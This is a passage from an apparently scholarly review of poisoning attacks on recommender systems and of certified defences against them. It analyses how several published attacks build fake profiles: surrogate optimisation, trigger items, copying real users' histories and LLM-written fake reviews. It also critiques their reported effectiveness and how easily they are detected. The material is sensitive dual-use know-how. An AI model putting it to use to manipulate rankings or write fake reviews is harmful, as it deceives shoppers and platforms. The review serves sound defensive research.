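Jia and colleagues use subsets of 500 by default on this dataset. On these figures, their guarantee covers only attacks in which fake profiles number less than 0.5% of users, well below the size of a typical attack. Smaller subsets extend the guarantee to more fake profiles but leave each recommender with less training data.

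### How strong the guarantees are

Jia and colleagues express the guarantee as a measure of quality called certified precision. They hold back some of the films each user has rated and calculate what share of the ten recommendations must come from those films under any attack of a given size. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) gives figures for both PORE and its own method on MovieLens-100k, which has 943 users.

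| Fake profiles | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE | 0.203 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Node-aware smoothing | 0.209 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.018 |

Without an attack, about two of PORE's ten recommendations are films from the held-back set. With three fake profiles, PORE guarantees only about half a film per user, and with ten (1% of users), only 0.15. These are minimums, and a real attack with ten profiles might do very little harm, since one fake profile among hundreds will often leave a recommender's first choice unchanged.

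The newer method does slightly better because it assumes a weaker attacker. Each fake profile may rate at most ten films, whereas PORE lets it rate the entire catalogue. The newer method also randomly deletes individual ratings as well as whole users, so a fake profile may lose all its ratings even when the system selects it. Jia and colleagues themselves suggest limiting the number of ratings per fake profile, noting that on MovieLens-100k a single fake profile that rated everything would add 1.7% to the total and be easy to spot.

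Voting lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all, when there is no attack. On MovieLens-1M, Jia and colleagues found that precision fell from 0.270 to 0.263 with a method that compares items, and rose from 0.324 to 0.363 with Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which trains a model to score the items a user chose above the others. They ran this comparison with subsets of 1,000 users, which give the weakest protection in the table above, but they report similar accuracy at other sizes, so the result probably doesn't depend on that choice.

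The larger drawback is computing time. It grows in proportion to the number of recommenders and the size of the subsets, although the recommenders can train in parallel. For MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues reduced the number of recommenders from 100,000 to 1,000. A commercial platform has far more data and may retrain often.

The platform also needs data free of fake profiles to calculate the guarantee. Researchers can treat every profile in a public dataset as genuine, but the operator of a working shop can't be sure that all its existing profiles are.

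### Promotion and the attacker's budget

PORE covers only untargeted attacks, and a guarantee that good films stay on the list does little to stop an attacker from promoting a chosen film. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of the ten films on every user's list are good, the attacker's film can still take the remaining place on every list.

In the worst case, even one fake profile might be enough to get a film onto a recommendation list. The profile appears in about 5% of subsets of 300 users. If it could sway all of those, its film could outrank any other with less than about 5% of the votes, and the tenth film on a list may well have less than that. Jia and colleagues leave promotion as an open problem, which would require an upper limit on how many genuine users could receive the target item. Such a limit would be useful because *IndirectAD* (2025) reports greater exposure for target items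 with fake profiles equal to only 0.05% of users, which would be three accounts on MovieLens-1M.

Recent work on certified defences has addressed problems other than fake profiles in recommenders. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) proves a limit on how far creators can raise new items in a ranking by editing their covers and titles. The limit is loose, partly because the calculation lets a creator make a different claim to each user, when in practice everyone sees the same cover. *AuditVotes* (2025) develops provable defences for graph neural networks, and *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does so for language models that retrieve documents. *GuardAgent* (2026) divides defences against poisoned recommendations into robust training and detection, neither of which normally comes with a proof.

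All the proofs about fake profiles also take the attacker's budget as given. Yan and Van Roy fix the share of the data that is fake, while Resnick and Sami, and Jia and colleagues, fix the number of fake accounts. On a real platform, the price of accounts and the operator's ability to detect fake ones limit that number, but the theorems cover neither. Yan and Van Roy consider asking every user for a credit card number, but they expect this to drive people away from a site like YouTube, where most visitors buy nothing. *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost* (Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer, 2010) analyses the cost of manipulating a ranking, but as a separate problem.

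The proofs therefore cannot show whether Zhang and Chen are right about black-box attacks. A guarantee against 10 fake profiles is of little use to a platform where an attacker can create 60. But even where the guarantee no longer holds, an outsider may not be able to work out what those 60 profiles should contain.

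## Offline experiments in which the attacker holds some of the platform's own data

An attacker who holds some of a platform's interaction records can train a surrogate model on them, adjust the fake profiles until they promote the target item on the surrogate, and then inject those profiles into the real system. In the camping shop, the flask's maker could have copied the purchase table and tried every pair of companion products offline. A tent and a stove put the flask on all four lists, while a tent and a lamp put it on only three. Whether this works on a real platform depends on how well the profiles transfer and whether an outsider can get the records.

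### Designing profiles on a surrogate

With a surrogate in place of the target model, the two nested problems of data poisoning take the following form. Let D be the records the attacker holds, F the fake profiles and θ the surrogate's parameters. The attacker looks for

the F that minimises A(θ*),

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D, θ) + L(F, θ).

L is the surrogate's ordinary training error, so θ* describes a recommender trained on the real and fake profiles together. A is the attack loss, which falls as the target item rises in real users' rankings.

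The attacker wants the highest possible hit ratio but cannot easily optimise it directly. Most small changes to a fake profile move the target item slightly without putting it on anyone's list, so the hit ratio stays the same and the attacker can't tell which changes help. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, use a smoother loss. For each user, they take the exponential of every item's score and compute the target item's share of the total, then add up the negative logarithms of these shares across users. For example, if the target item has a score of 1 for some user and the only other items have scores of 2 and 0, the target's share is e/(e² + e + 1), or 0.24, and the loss for that user is 1.41. If a change to a fake profile raises the target's score to 1.5, the loss falls to 1.05. The target item is still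 in second place, but the attacker can tell from the lower loss that the change helped.

Retraining the surrogate to test each possible change would take far too long, so the attacker calculates the effect of each fake rating, as in the white-box attacks described earlier but using the surrogate. An exact calculation has to follow the effect through every step of the surrogate's training and store the parameters from each step. Lin and colleagues follow the effect through only the last step, a shortcut from Tang and colleagues' 2020 attack. The calculation also treats ratings as continuous numbers, which the attacker must convert to whole-star ratings or purchase records before injecting them. Because of these approximations, the finished profiles may not be the best possible attack even on the surrogate.

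The attacker does all the repeated training on their own computer, as in LOKI. The target model needs to train on the fake profiles only once, which a working platform will do on its own schedule. For these attacks, Zhang and Chen's objection about retraining therefore matters less than their objection about data.

### A 20% rise and a 4,000-fold rise

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of transfer. The fake profiles were designed for a recommender that treats users and items as points in a network, with a link for every rating. To make recommendations for Ana, the system follows links at random from her point, favouring those with high ratings and occasionally returning to the start. It recommends the items it reaches most often. Each fake user gave the target item the top rating and also rated ten filler items chosen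 by optimisation.

In their test, which they call black-box, they injected these profiles into a system based on matrix factorisation. The attacker did not know the algorithm but still had all users' ratings. The table gives HR@10, averaged over ten randomly chosen target items, when the number of fake users was 1% of the number of real users.

| | Fake users | No attack | Random profiles | Optimised profiles |
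|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k (943 users) | 9 | 0.0104 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| Amazon Instant Video (5,073 users) | 51 | 0.0001 | 0.4142 | 0.4158 |

The optimised profiles raised the hit ratio by about 20% on the film data and about 4,000-fold on the video data. The second multiple is so large partly because the starting ratio was close to zero, about half a user per target item. It is also very imprecise, because a ratio that rounds to 0.0001 could be anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015, which gives a true multiple between about 2,800 and 8,300. The final share of users is easier to interpret. After the attack, about 2,100 of the 5,073 video users had the target item in their top ten, which is a large effect. On the film data, the attack put the item in the top ten of about two more users out of 943.

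Comparing results by fold increase can even rank them in the wrong order. In a white-box test on the video data, 1% fake users raised the hit ratio of unpopular items about 580-fold and that of randomly chosen items only 33-fold. But the randomly chosen items still reached more users (6.3% against 5.8%) because their hit ratio was higher to begin with.

The table also shows that optimised profiles did almost no better than random ones on either dataset when used against a different algorithm. The likely explanation is the number of ratings per item. The average video had 4.5 ratings, so 51 new five-star ratings gave the target more than ten times as many as a typical video, and the system recommended it widely whatever else the fake users had rated. With half as many fake users, the hit ratio reached only 0.034, which suggests a threshold. The average film had about 59 ratings, and nine more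 made little difference.

On a sparse catalogue, an outsider may therefore not need any user's history to mount a crude attack. The experiment also provides little evidence that holding the platform's data helps against an unknown algorithm. The data did help in the white-box test, where the optimised profiles reached 0.0069 on the film data, compared with 0.0030 for the best alternative.

Fang and colleagues then trained a detector on examples of the attack and removed every account it flagged. In the white-box test on the film data, this cut the hit ratio from 0.0069 to 0.0024. The detector caught about 61% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the real ones. With nine fake users among 943 real ones, those rates mean the operator would remove about 45 real users to catch five or six fake ones.

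### Profiles modelled on real users

Lin and colleagues' attack, Leg-UP, takes a random sample of real profiles as templates, one for each fake account, and keeps some of the items in each. A neural network called the generator then produces ratings for those items. It learns separate thresholds for each account, so one fake user might give four stars where another gives five. Two other models guide the generator's training. A surrogate measures how well the profiles promote the target item, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker needs all of the data, not just the templates, because the surrogate trains on the full table of ratings.

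The experiments tested the attacks on 42 combinations of seven datasets and six kinds of target model. Leg-UP achieved the highest hit ratio in 30 of them, and the segment attack, a hand-made method, did so in eight. The segment attack requires much less knowledge than Leg-UP, because its fake users simply give top ratings to a few items that the intended audience likes and the lowest rating to their filler items.

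How well Leg-UP transferred depended heavily on the target model and the dataset. On MovieLens-100k, it put the target item in the top ten for 86% of users when the target model was SVD, a form of matrix factorisation, but for only 25% with another form of matrix factorisation. The figure was 1.5% with IAutoRec, a neural network that learns from each item's ratings. But on Amazon's car products, IAutoRec was the most vulnerable of the six models, with the target item on nearly every list. An attacker who cannot see the target model would have no obvious way to predict either result.

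Lin and colleagues injected 50 profiles into each dataset, equal to 6.4% of users in the smallest (FilmTrust, a film-rating site with 780 users) and 0.6% in the largest. On FilmTrust, the results depended heavily on the number of profiles. Against a neural recommender, HR@10 rose from 0.10 with 25 profiles to 0.45 with 50 and 0.62 with 75.

Making the profiles harder to detect also made the attack less effective. When Lin and colleagues removed the discriminator, the hit ratio against the same kind of recommender on MovieLens-100k rose from 0.18 to 0.56, but a separate detector caught 46% of the fake profiles, up from 36%. An attacker who expects weak detection might reasonably leave the discriminator out.

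### Promoting one item through another

*IndirectAD*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, tries to promote an item using far fewer fake accounts. The attacker chooses a second item, called the trigger, that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The fake accounts interact with both the trigger and the target item. Recommenders learn to associate items chosen by the same people, so users who are likely to be shown the trigger become more likely to be shown the target too. In the camping shop, the lamp might serve as a trigger for the flask.

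The attacker finds a trigger by taking one optimisation step towards promoting each candidate item on the surrogate and picking the one whose attack loss falls most. Trying all 20,679 books in one dataset took almost three and a half hours, while trying only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the final hit ratio. The attacker then optimises the rest of the fake interactions to promote both the trigger and the target item, by default with equal weight on each.

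The main experiment uses Amazon book reviews from 21,965 users after filtering. The attacker holds the records of half of these users, and the target model trains on the full dataset. The attacker's surrogate is WRMF, a matrix factorisation method for data such as clicks and purchases. The table shows HR@20 when the target model is also WRMF. The direct attack comes from Tang and colleagues and uses no trigger.

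| Intended audience | Fake profiles | Direct attack | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with similar histories | 10 | 0 | 1.1429% |
| Users with similar histories | 5 | 0 | 0.3810% |
| A random third of users | 10 | 0 | 0.4019% |
| A random third of users | 5 | 0 | 0.0117% |
| A random third, in tests of detection | 10 | 0.3059% | 0.7375% |
| A random third, in tests of detection | 5 | 0.1530% | 0.1857% |

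The main comparison is in the first two rows, where the direct attack achieved nothing. The last two rows make that result look less secure, because the direct attack put the target item on some lists even though the dataset, model and method of choosing the audience were the same as in the two rows above them. With ten profiles, the trigger still more than doubled the hit ratio. With five, its advantage was 0.03 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of its own results (0.05).

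The experiment in the table also gives the attacker a considerable advantage. The surrogate uses the same algorithm and settings as the target model, as if the attacker had guessed both correctly. The paper separately tests whether the attack transfers to two neural recommenders. For the group with similar histories, ten profiles achieved 0.76% on both, while five achieved 0.48% on one and 0.10% on the other. The attack can therefore work across algorithms, though again unevenly.

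These percentages represent few people. For users with similar histories, 1.1429% and 0.3810% correspond exactly to 12 and 4 users out of 1,050, but the paper does not give the size of this group, and it may have been smaller. The random-audience results in the third and fourth rows are multiples of 1/25,627, and 25,627 is seven times 3,661, which is a third of the users whose records the attacker holds. The paper therefore probably adds up hits over seven target items or runs. If it did the same for users with similar histories, that group had only 150 members, and the 12 hits amount to fewer than two users per run. For the random audience, 0.4019% is about 15 of 3,661 users.

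On MovieLens-1M, where 0.05% meant a single fake profile, the attack raised WRMF's hit ratio from 5.82% to 6.20%. This rise of less than 0.4 points could easily be ordinary variation, because the hit ratio without any attack differed by more than that between the two sets of runs (5.36% and 5.82%).

The paper also tests how easily a defender could find the fake profiles. It scores a detector by the probability that it ranks a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. An older detector scored at most 0.22, which means it consistently ranked fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. The paper treats this as a failure to detect the attack, but a defender who noticed could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78. A simple check of how often pairs of items occur together scored 0.72 against ten profiles that all contained both the trigger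 and the target. When only 30% of the profiles contained both, the score fell to 0.61, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

### From ratios to accounts

In the table below, the last column applies each experiment's share of fake profiles to a platform with one million users.

| Experiment | Fake profiles | Share of users | Accounts per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-UP on FilmTrust | 50 | 6.4% | 64,000 |
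| Optimised profiles on Amazon Instant Video | 51 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Trigger attack on Amazon Books | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Trigger attack on Amazon Books | 5 | 0.05% | 500 |

Even these figures may be too high for the trigger attack, because *IndirectAD* calculates its ratios from the half of the users whose records the attacker holds. Ten profiles are 0.046% of all 21,965 users, and five are 0.023%. The same percentages of the larger platform's users would be about 455 and 228 accounts.

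The conversion assumes that the same share of fake users would have the same effect on a larger platform, which none of these experiments tests. On a larger platform, a competing product may have thousands of ratings instead of a handful. If the target item has to overtake that product, whether the same share is enough depends on how ratings are spread across the catalogue.

A lower share also does not necessarily mean that each account reaches more real users. The 51 fake users on Amazon Instant Video reached about 41 real users each, while the ten profiles on Amazon Books reached about 1.5 each in the random audience. The comparison is rough because the datasets, target models and list lengths differ, but a seller who can afford more accounts might do better with the cruder attack.

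The low ratios in *IndirectAD* reduce the number of accounts an attacker must control, but each account still has to pass registration checks and behave plausibly over time. The platform may also run bot detection and look for suspicious networks of accounts. The experiments include none of these checks beyond the two detectors. *IndirectAD* therefore presents its results as evidence of a risk on public benchmark data, and does not claim that the attack would succeed against a commercial platform's full defences.

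### Can an outsider get the records?

Researchers disagree about how much of a platform's data an outsider could obtain. Fang and colleagues say that ratings are usually public and that an attacker can collect them. Lin and colleagues cite Yelp and Dianping, a Chinese review site, where anyone can open a user's page and read their past reviews. Zhang and Chen, as described earlier, argue that users' histories are largely hidden on YouTube, TikTok and Amazon. Both sides may be right about their own examples, but even on a review site, the recommender may learn from clicks and searches that no public page shows.

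*IndirectAD* does not cite Zhang and Chen, but it suggests a way around their objection. Large research datasets from Amazon and Steam are already public, so an attacker can train a surrogate without collecting anyone's current history. This reasonably answers the claim that outsiders have no interaction data at all, but does not show that the available data are good enough.

One difficulty is that the public data are some years old, as the paper acknowledges. They cannot include products launched since, which are the kind a seller might want to promote. The attacker could add a new product to the surrogate with no interactions, but the trigger and fillers would still have to be products that people buy today. Another difficulty is that the Amazon data consist of reviews, whereas Amazon can also use purchases and page views, most of which presumably never lead to a review.

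The experiment does not test either difficulty, because the attacker's half of the data and the target model's training data come from the same public dataset and were collected in the same way. Withholding half of the users tests how well the attack works without data on those users, but not how well it works when years or kinds of behaviour are missing. According to the paper, transfer would probably suffer if the attacker had to use data from an unrelated platform.

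Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, agree with Zhang and Chen about access to complete data. They argue that platforms may restrict or deliberately alter what outsiders can see, and that an attacker may lack the resources to collect the rest. They ran their own attack with all of the data and again with half. Across five target models and two datasets, halving the data lowered HR@10 by 4% to 14%. An attacker therefore seems able to succeed without complete data, at least if the available half resembles the missing half. Yang and colleagues did not test smaller fractions, so their results do not show how little data would be enough.

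### Reviews written by a language model

Yang and colleagues' attack, RAGAN, also adds written reviews to each fake profile. Some recommenders learn from review text, and a convincing review makes an extreme rating look less suspicious to human readers. An earlier attack by the same group, R-Trojan, required the platform's full data and used GPT-2, an early language model whose reviews were often repetitive or factually wrong. RAGAN uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts pictures as well as text.

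Suppose a fake user must give five stars to a guitar tuner. The system finds products with similar pictures and collects real five-star reviews of them. It favours reviews of the most similar products and, for each product, those that match its description most closely. It puts three reviews by different people into the prompt as examples, together with the products' names, pictures and descriptions. The prompt also specifies a style, such as that of a customer who cares mainly about price. The attacker does not have to train the language model, and product pages and reviews are often public.

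A separate network generates the ratings, starting from real profiles much as Leg-UP does. Yang and colleagues choose those profiles less randomly, preferring users with long histories who have bought products similar to the target item. The surrogate and the discriminator both take the reviews as well as the ratings as input.

The table shows HR@10 on the Amazon Musical Instruments dataset, which has 1,429 users. The number of fake users was 3% of the number of real ones, or about 43 accounts. On a platform with a million users, the same share would be 30,000 fake accounts.

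| Target model | Random profiles | R-Trojan | RAGAN, half the data | RAGAN, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| NCF (neural network) | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| LightGCN (graph network) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

None of these three target models reads reviews, so the text can only have helped during the design of the attack, by giving the surrogate better information about which ratings to use. Yang and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, since the hit ratio against WRMF fell from 0.63 to 0.56 without the retrieved examples in the prompt.

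Reviews have a more direct effect on DeepCoNN, a recommender that learns from them. Adding 0.5% fake users, about seven accounts, moved the target item from no one's top ten to 33% of users' top tens. R-Trojan reached 12% with the same number of accounts. The effect is large for seven accounts, but the dataset is very small, with 900 products averaging 11 reviews each. On the Yelp data, which have about twice as many reviews per item, the same share of fake users put the target item in 8% of users' top tens.

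The evidence that the profiles would escape detection is weaker. Yang and colleagues plot real and fake profiles together and show that they overlap, but the plot uses the representation of the profiles from the discriminator that the attack was trained to deceive. They also report that RAGAN's reviews are more predictable to another language model than R-Trojan's, which they take as a sign of natural writing. But text can be predictable to a language model because a language model wrote it, so this measure cannot show that a platform would accept the reviews as human. They did not test the attack against an independent detector because, they say, existing ones examine only ratings.

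A current model would presumably write better reviews than Gemini 1.5, which dates from 2024, but the attacker would still need as many accounts. Lin and colleagues also point out that some shops accept ratings only from people who have bought the product, so the attacker would have to buy every item in a fake profile.

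## Offline experiments in which the attacker brings knowledge from outside the platform

An attacker who cannot obtain a platform's records may be able to use similar information, such as user histories from a rival service or facts about the items. Zhang and Chen object that attackers cannot count on having good knowledge of this kind. The objection is more serious the harder the knowledge is to get and the worse the attacks do without it. Most published experiments focus on designing a stronger attack, but their comparisons also give some evidence on both points.

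### Copying customers from another platform

In CopyAttack, Fan and colleagues copy real users' histories from one platform, the source, and replay them through new accounts on the platform under attack. The two platforms must share much of their catalogue, and both must carry the target item. Fan and colleagues copy histories because one produced by a real person should be harder to recognise as fake than an invented one.

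The attacker first has to decide which users to copy. CopyAttack considers only users on the source platform who have interacted with the target item. It groups source users with similar tastes into a tree, and a small neural network at each fork learns which branch to take. With 93,702 source users and a three-level tree, CopyAttack makes three choices, each among at most 46 branches, instead of one choice among all the users.

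Another network then keeps a window of the chosen history around the target item, and decides how much to keep, from 10% to 100%. For example, if the target is the fifth of ten films and the network chooses 50%, the fake account gets films three to seven. This saves effort and keeps the films the person watched around the same time as the target.

After every three injections, the attacker reads the recommendations shown to 50 spy users and calculates the share of their lists that include the target item. The networks learn from this share by reinforcement learning. An attack with the full budget of 30 profiles therefore requires ten readings and 80 accounts, including the 50 spies.

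Fan and colleagues attacked MovieLens-10M with profiles from Flixster, another film site, and MovieLens-20M with profiles from Netflix. Flixster had 5,815 of the 6,984 films in MovieLens-10M, and Netflix had 5,193 of the 8,325 in MovieLens-20M. The target model was PinSage, a graph network that computes each user's vector from the items the user is linked to. Its parameters stayed fixed during the attack. Each of the 50 target films had fewer than ten interactions.

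| Profiles injected | HR@20, MovieLens-10M | Films per profile | HR@20, MovieLens-20M | Films per profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0378 | | 0.0461 | |
| Random source users | 0.0391 | 46 | 0.0468 | 124 |
| Random users who have the target, whole history | 0.1166 | 1,350 | 0.0581 | 593 |
| The same, 40% of the history | 0.1203 | 495 | 0.1016 | 203 |
| CopyAttack | 0.2596 | 695 | 0.2704 | 255 |

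CopyAttack multiplied the hit ratio by about seven on the first dataset and six on the second. Part of the gain came from choosing users whose profiles included the target film, and the rest came from the learned selection and clipping.

### A hit ratio close to chance

These scores probably come from ranking the target film against only 100 others. Fan and colleagues describe this procedure for measuring the recommender's accuracy but don't say whether they also used it for the attack. However, *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, which shares three authors with the CopyAttack paper, ranks its target items among 100 sampled ones and cites CopyAttack as the precedent.

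The scores before the attack suggest the same conclusion. If all 6,984 films were ranked, a random film would reach the top 20 with probability 0.003. A hit ratio of 0.0378 would then mean that these obscure films reached the top 20 at 13 times the chance rate before the attack, which is hard to believe.

If the ranking was sampled, chance is 0.198 for the top 20, and CopyAttack's scores of 0.2596 and 0.2704 are only about a third higher. The attack moved films from well below average in the model's ranking to slightly above average. A place in the sampled top 20 is roughly equivalent to a place in the first 1,400 of the 6,984 films. For the top five, the score after the attack was below chance (0.0495) on MovieLens-10M, at 0.0415, and above it on MovieLens-20M, at 0.0797. Some of these hits may also be in the top 20 of the full catalogue, but the sampled scores are not enough to tell how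 many.

### Thirty accounts and 20,850 actions

Thirty profiles are only 0.16% of the users in the MovieLens-10M data, but at 695 films each they require about 20,850 actions, almost 5% of all the interactions in the target dataset. Against MovieLens-20M, the total is 7,650 actions, or 0.9%.

The profiles are this long because the target films are obscure. CopyAttack can copy only users who have seen the target film, and people who have seen an obscure film have often seen a great many others. The fake profiles are about 30 times as long as the average real one, which has 23 films in the MovieLens-10M data. Fan and colleagues kept only five-star ratings, which probably shortens the real histories and exaggerates the gap. Even so, a simple check for unusually long histories might find most of the fakes. Fan and colleagues did not run a detector, so their argument that copied profiles are harder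 to spot is untested.

The attack also works best on films that are already popular, which have the least need for promotion. Fan and colleagues divided the catalogue into ten groups by popularity and found that the most popular 30% of films were the vulnerable ones.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with invented profiles that contain the target film. Copying random users achieved nothing, but most of those users would never have seen an obscure target. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of using real histories from the effect of including the target.

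### Using facts about the items

KGAttack, the method in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, uses a knowledge graph instead of other people's histories. The graph stores facts as links, such as one from *Avatar* to James Cameron labelled "director", so two films by the same director are two links apart. An attacker promoting the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, for example, can see from the shared actors and producers that the first would be a good film to pair with it.

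KGAttack first turns the graph into vectors. It adjusts them until the vector for *Avatar* plus the vector for "director" is close to the vector for James Cameron, and does the same for the other facts. Items with similar attributes end up with similar vectors. Another network then refines these vectors by combining each item's with those of its neighbours in the graph.

A fake profile starts with the target item and grows one item at a time. At each step the program picks an item already in the profile as an anchor and collects a pool of items a few links away from it. It then chooses the next item from this pool, which holds 200 films in the MovieLens experiment and 50 items in the others. The program learns how to make both choices from spy users, as CopyAttack does. Part of the time it must use the target as the anchor, so that the profile doesn't drift too far from the target.

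The attacker had 75 profiles per dataset, with 16 items each on MovieLens-1M and Book-Crossing (a site for readers) and four each on the music service Last.FM. That is at most 1,200 actions, far fewer than CopyAttack needed, but the profiles equaled between 0.6% of users (on Book-Crossing) and 4% (on Last.FM). The target model was again PinSage with fixed parameters. The table gives HR@20 for ten target items with fewer than ten interactions each, and chance was again about 0.198.

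| Attack | Uses the graph | Learns from feedback | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target plus random items | no | no | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| Target plus its neighbours in the graph | yes | no | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | no | yes | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| PoisonRec with the graph added | yes | yes | 0.628 | 0.930 | 0.438 |
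| KGAttack | yes | yes | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

Profiles made of the target item and random items, which require no outside knowledge, raised the hit ratio on MovieLens-1M from zero to 0.464. The CopyAttack paper lacks this comparison. The result suggests that much of the effect of such attacks comes from adding interactions with an item that has very few, but it doesn't prove that copying real histories was pointless, because the datasets and budgets differ.

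### How much the graph contributes

PoisonRec, which learns from the target's responses without using a graph, came close to KGAttack on all three datasets, trailing it by 0.062 on MovieLens-1M, 0.004 on Book-Crossing and 0.010 on Last.FM.

The two smaller leads could easily be due to chance. Every hit ratio reported for KGAttack and PoisonRec is a multiple of 0.002, which is consistent with each coming from 500 recommendation lists. If so, KGAttack led by two lists on Book-Crossing and five on Last.FM. On MovieLens-1M it led by 31, which is about twice the standard error if the lists are independent. They probably are not, because there were only ten target items and some may be much easier to promote than others. KGAttack's lead in the top ten was clearer on Book-Crossing (0.788 against 0.748) and still substantial on MovieLens-1M (0.184 against 0.138), so the method may have some advantage.

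It is less clear that the graph is responsible, because KGAttack also chooses items differently. The fairest test is to add the graph to PoisonRec and keep the rest of the method as similar as possible. This raised the hit ratio by 0.018 on MovieLens-1M, left it unchanged on Book-Crossing and lowered it by 0.004 on Last.FM.

KGAttack's advantage on MovieLens-1M also depended on its settings. It scored 0.672 with pools drawn from up to two links away but 0.514 with three links, well below PoisonRec. An attacker would not know the best setting in advance and would have to use accounts and queries to find it.

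An attack that depends on outside knowledge should fail or become much weaker without it, but an attacker who lacks a knowledge graph could use PoisonRec instead of KGAttack and do nearly as well. Zhang and Chen's objection about outside knowledge is therefore weak in the case of KGAttack, although the attacker still needs feedback from the target.

The graph may matter more to an attacker who can't get feedback. Choosing companions from the graph instead of at random raised the hit ratio on Book-Crossing from 0.706 to 0.862. It helped slightly on Last.FM but hurt on MovieLens-1M, where the average film has almost 300 neighbours within two links, many of them probably only loosely related to it.

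Even the Book-Crossing gain might arise mainly because restricting the choice to books in the graph steers the attacker towards popular titles, which a bestseller list would do as well. The graph covers 14,114 of the site's 306,776 books, presumably the better-known ones. The average book in the dataset has fewer than four interactions, so a random companion is likely to be one that hardly anyone has read.

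The graph made a clearer difference in attacks on KGCN, a recommender that also uses a knowledge graph. Both the simple attack and PoisonRec improved markedly when given the graph. Knowing who directed a film is more useful to an attacker if the platform recommends films because they share a director.

### Learning from an unrelated platform

PC-Attack (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*) tries to use data from other platforms without needing any shared items or users. It is based on the observation that purchase networks on different platforms have similar shapes. For example, a few items attract many buyers, and people who buy the same item tend to have bought other items in common. A program could learn such patterns from restaurant reviews and apply them to car parts.

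The program trains on the source network with the names of users and items removed. It builds two views of the network around each user or item, one a small piece explored by random walks and the other an ordered list of neighbours and their neighbours. It learns to give similar vectors to the two views of the same user or item and to keep the vectors of different users or items apart.

The attacker then gathers data from the target platform, starting with a popular product, moving to the people who bought it and the other things they bought, and stopping at 10% of the platform's records. The attacker also needs a list of people who have interacted with the target item and the approximate numbers of users and items.

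PC-Attack uses this information to simulate how the vectors might look after a successful attack, when the target item has become similar to everything else. It samples 50 users who the simulation predicts would like the target item, then fills a fake profile with items those users have in common and ten popular items. It doesn't query the target recommender or train a surrogate.

Zeng and colleagues trained the program on Yelp reviews, then injected 50 profiles into each of three other datasets to attack seven target models. The next table gives HR@50 for two of those models. The random profiles are the hand-made kind described earlier. Leg-UP had access to all of the platform's data.

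| Dataset | Target model | PC-Attack, 10% of the data | PC-Attack, all the data | Random profiles | Leg-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | LightGCN | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| FilmTrust | NCF | 0.954 | 0.927 | 0.893 | 0.952 |
| Amazon car products | LightGCN | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| Amazon car products | NCF | 0.648 | 0.857 | 0.746 | 0.771 |
| Amazon tools | LightGCN | 0.206 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
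| Amazon tools | NCF | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.883 | 0.851 |

With a tenth of the data, PC-Attack beat all seven rival methods in 8 of the 21 combinations of dataset and target model, which is a good result against methods such as Leg-UP. But random profiles, which require far less information, beat it in 8 other combinations, including five of the seven models on the tools data. This fits Fang and colleagues' results with random profiles on sparse data.

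The published results omit the hit ratio without an attack, so readers cannot tell how much of a score such as 0.95 on FilmTrust is due to the fake profiles. They also list identical scores in all 21 combinations for two of the rival methods, the segment attack and AUSH (an earlier attack by Lin and colleagues), so at least one column is presumably wrong.

Zeng and colleagues did not test a version without training on Yelp, so it is also unclear whether the outside data helped. When they attacked FilmTrust using three different source datasets, the results were nearly the same. They conclude that the patterns are common to all three, but the scores would also be similar if the source data made little difference. The source did seem to matter for the car products, where training on Amazon tools instead of Yelp cut the hit ratio against one model from 0.156 to 0.047, even though the tools and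 car products both come from Amazon. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the tools dataset being smaller, so for PC-Attack the amount of outside data may matter more than how closely it matches the target.

Any large public dataset could therefore serve as the source. A tenth of the target's own data is harder to get. Zeng and colleagues say that a visitor to Amazon can click from a popular item to its buyers and then to some of their other purchases, but Zhang and Chen's account of Amazon, described earlier, contradicts this. Starting from an obscure item instead of a popular one made the attack much weaker, because there were too few connections to follow. Having all the data instead of a tenth raised the average hit ratio over the 21 combinations only moderately, from 0.49 to 0.54, and the attack scored higher with a tenth in 10 of them. On FilmTrust, Zeng and colleagues found that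 the attack weakened gradually as the share of data fell, so an even smaller sample might still be of some use.

### Practising on the source platform

In a more recent paper, *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues extend CopyAttack by training a surrogate recommender on the source platform's data. The attacker can then learn partly from the surrogate and partly from the target's responses.

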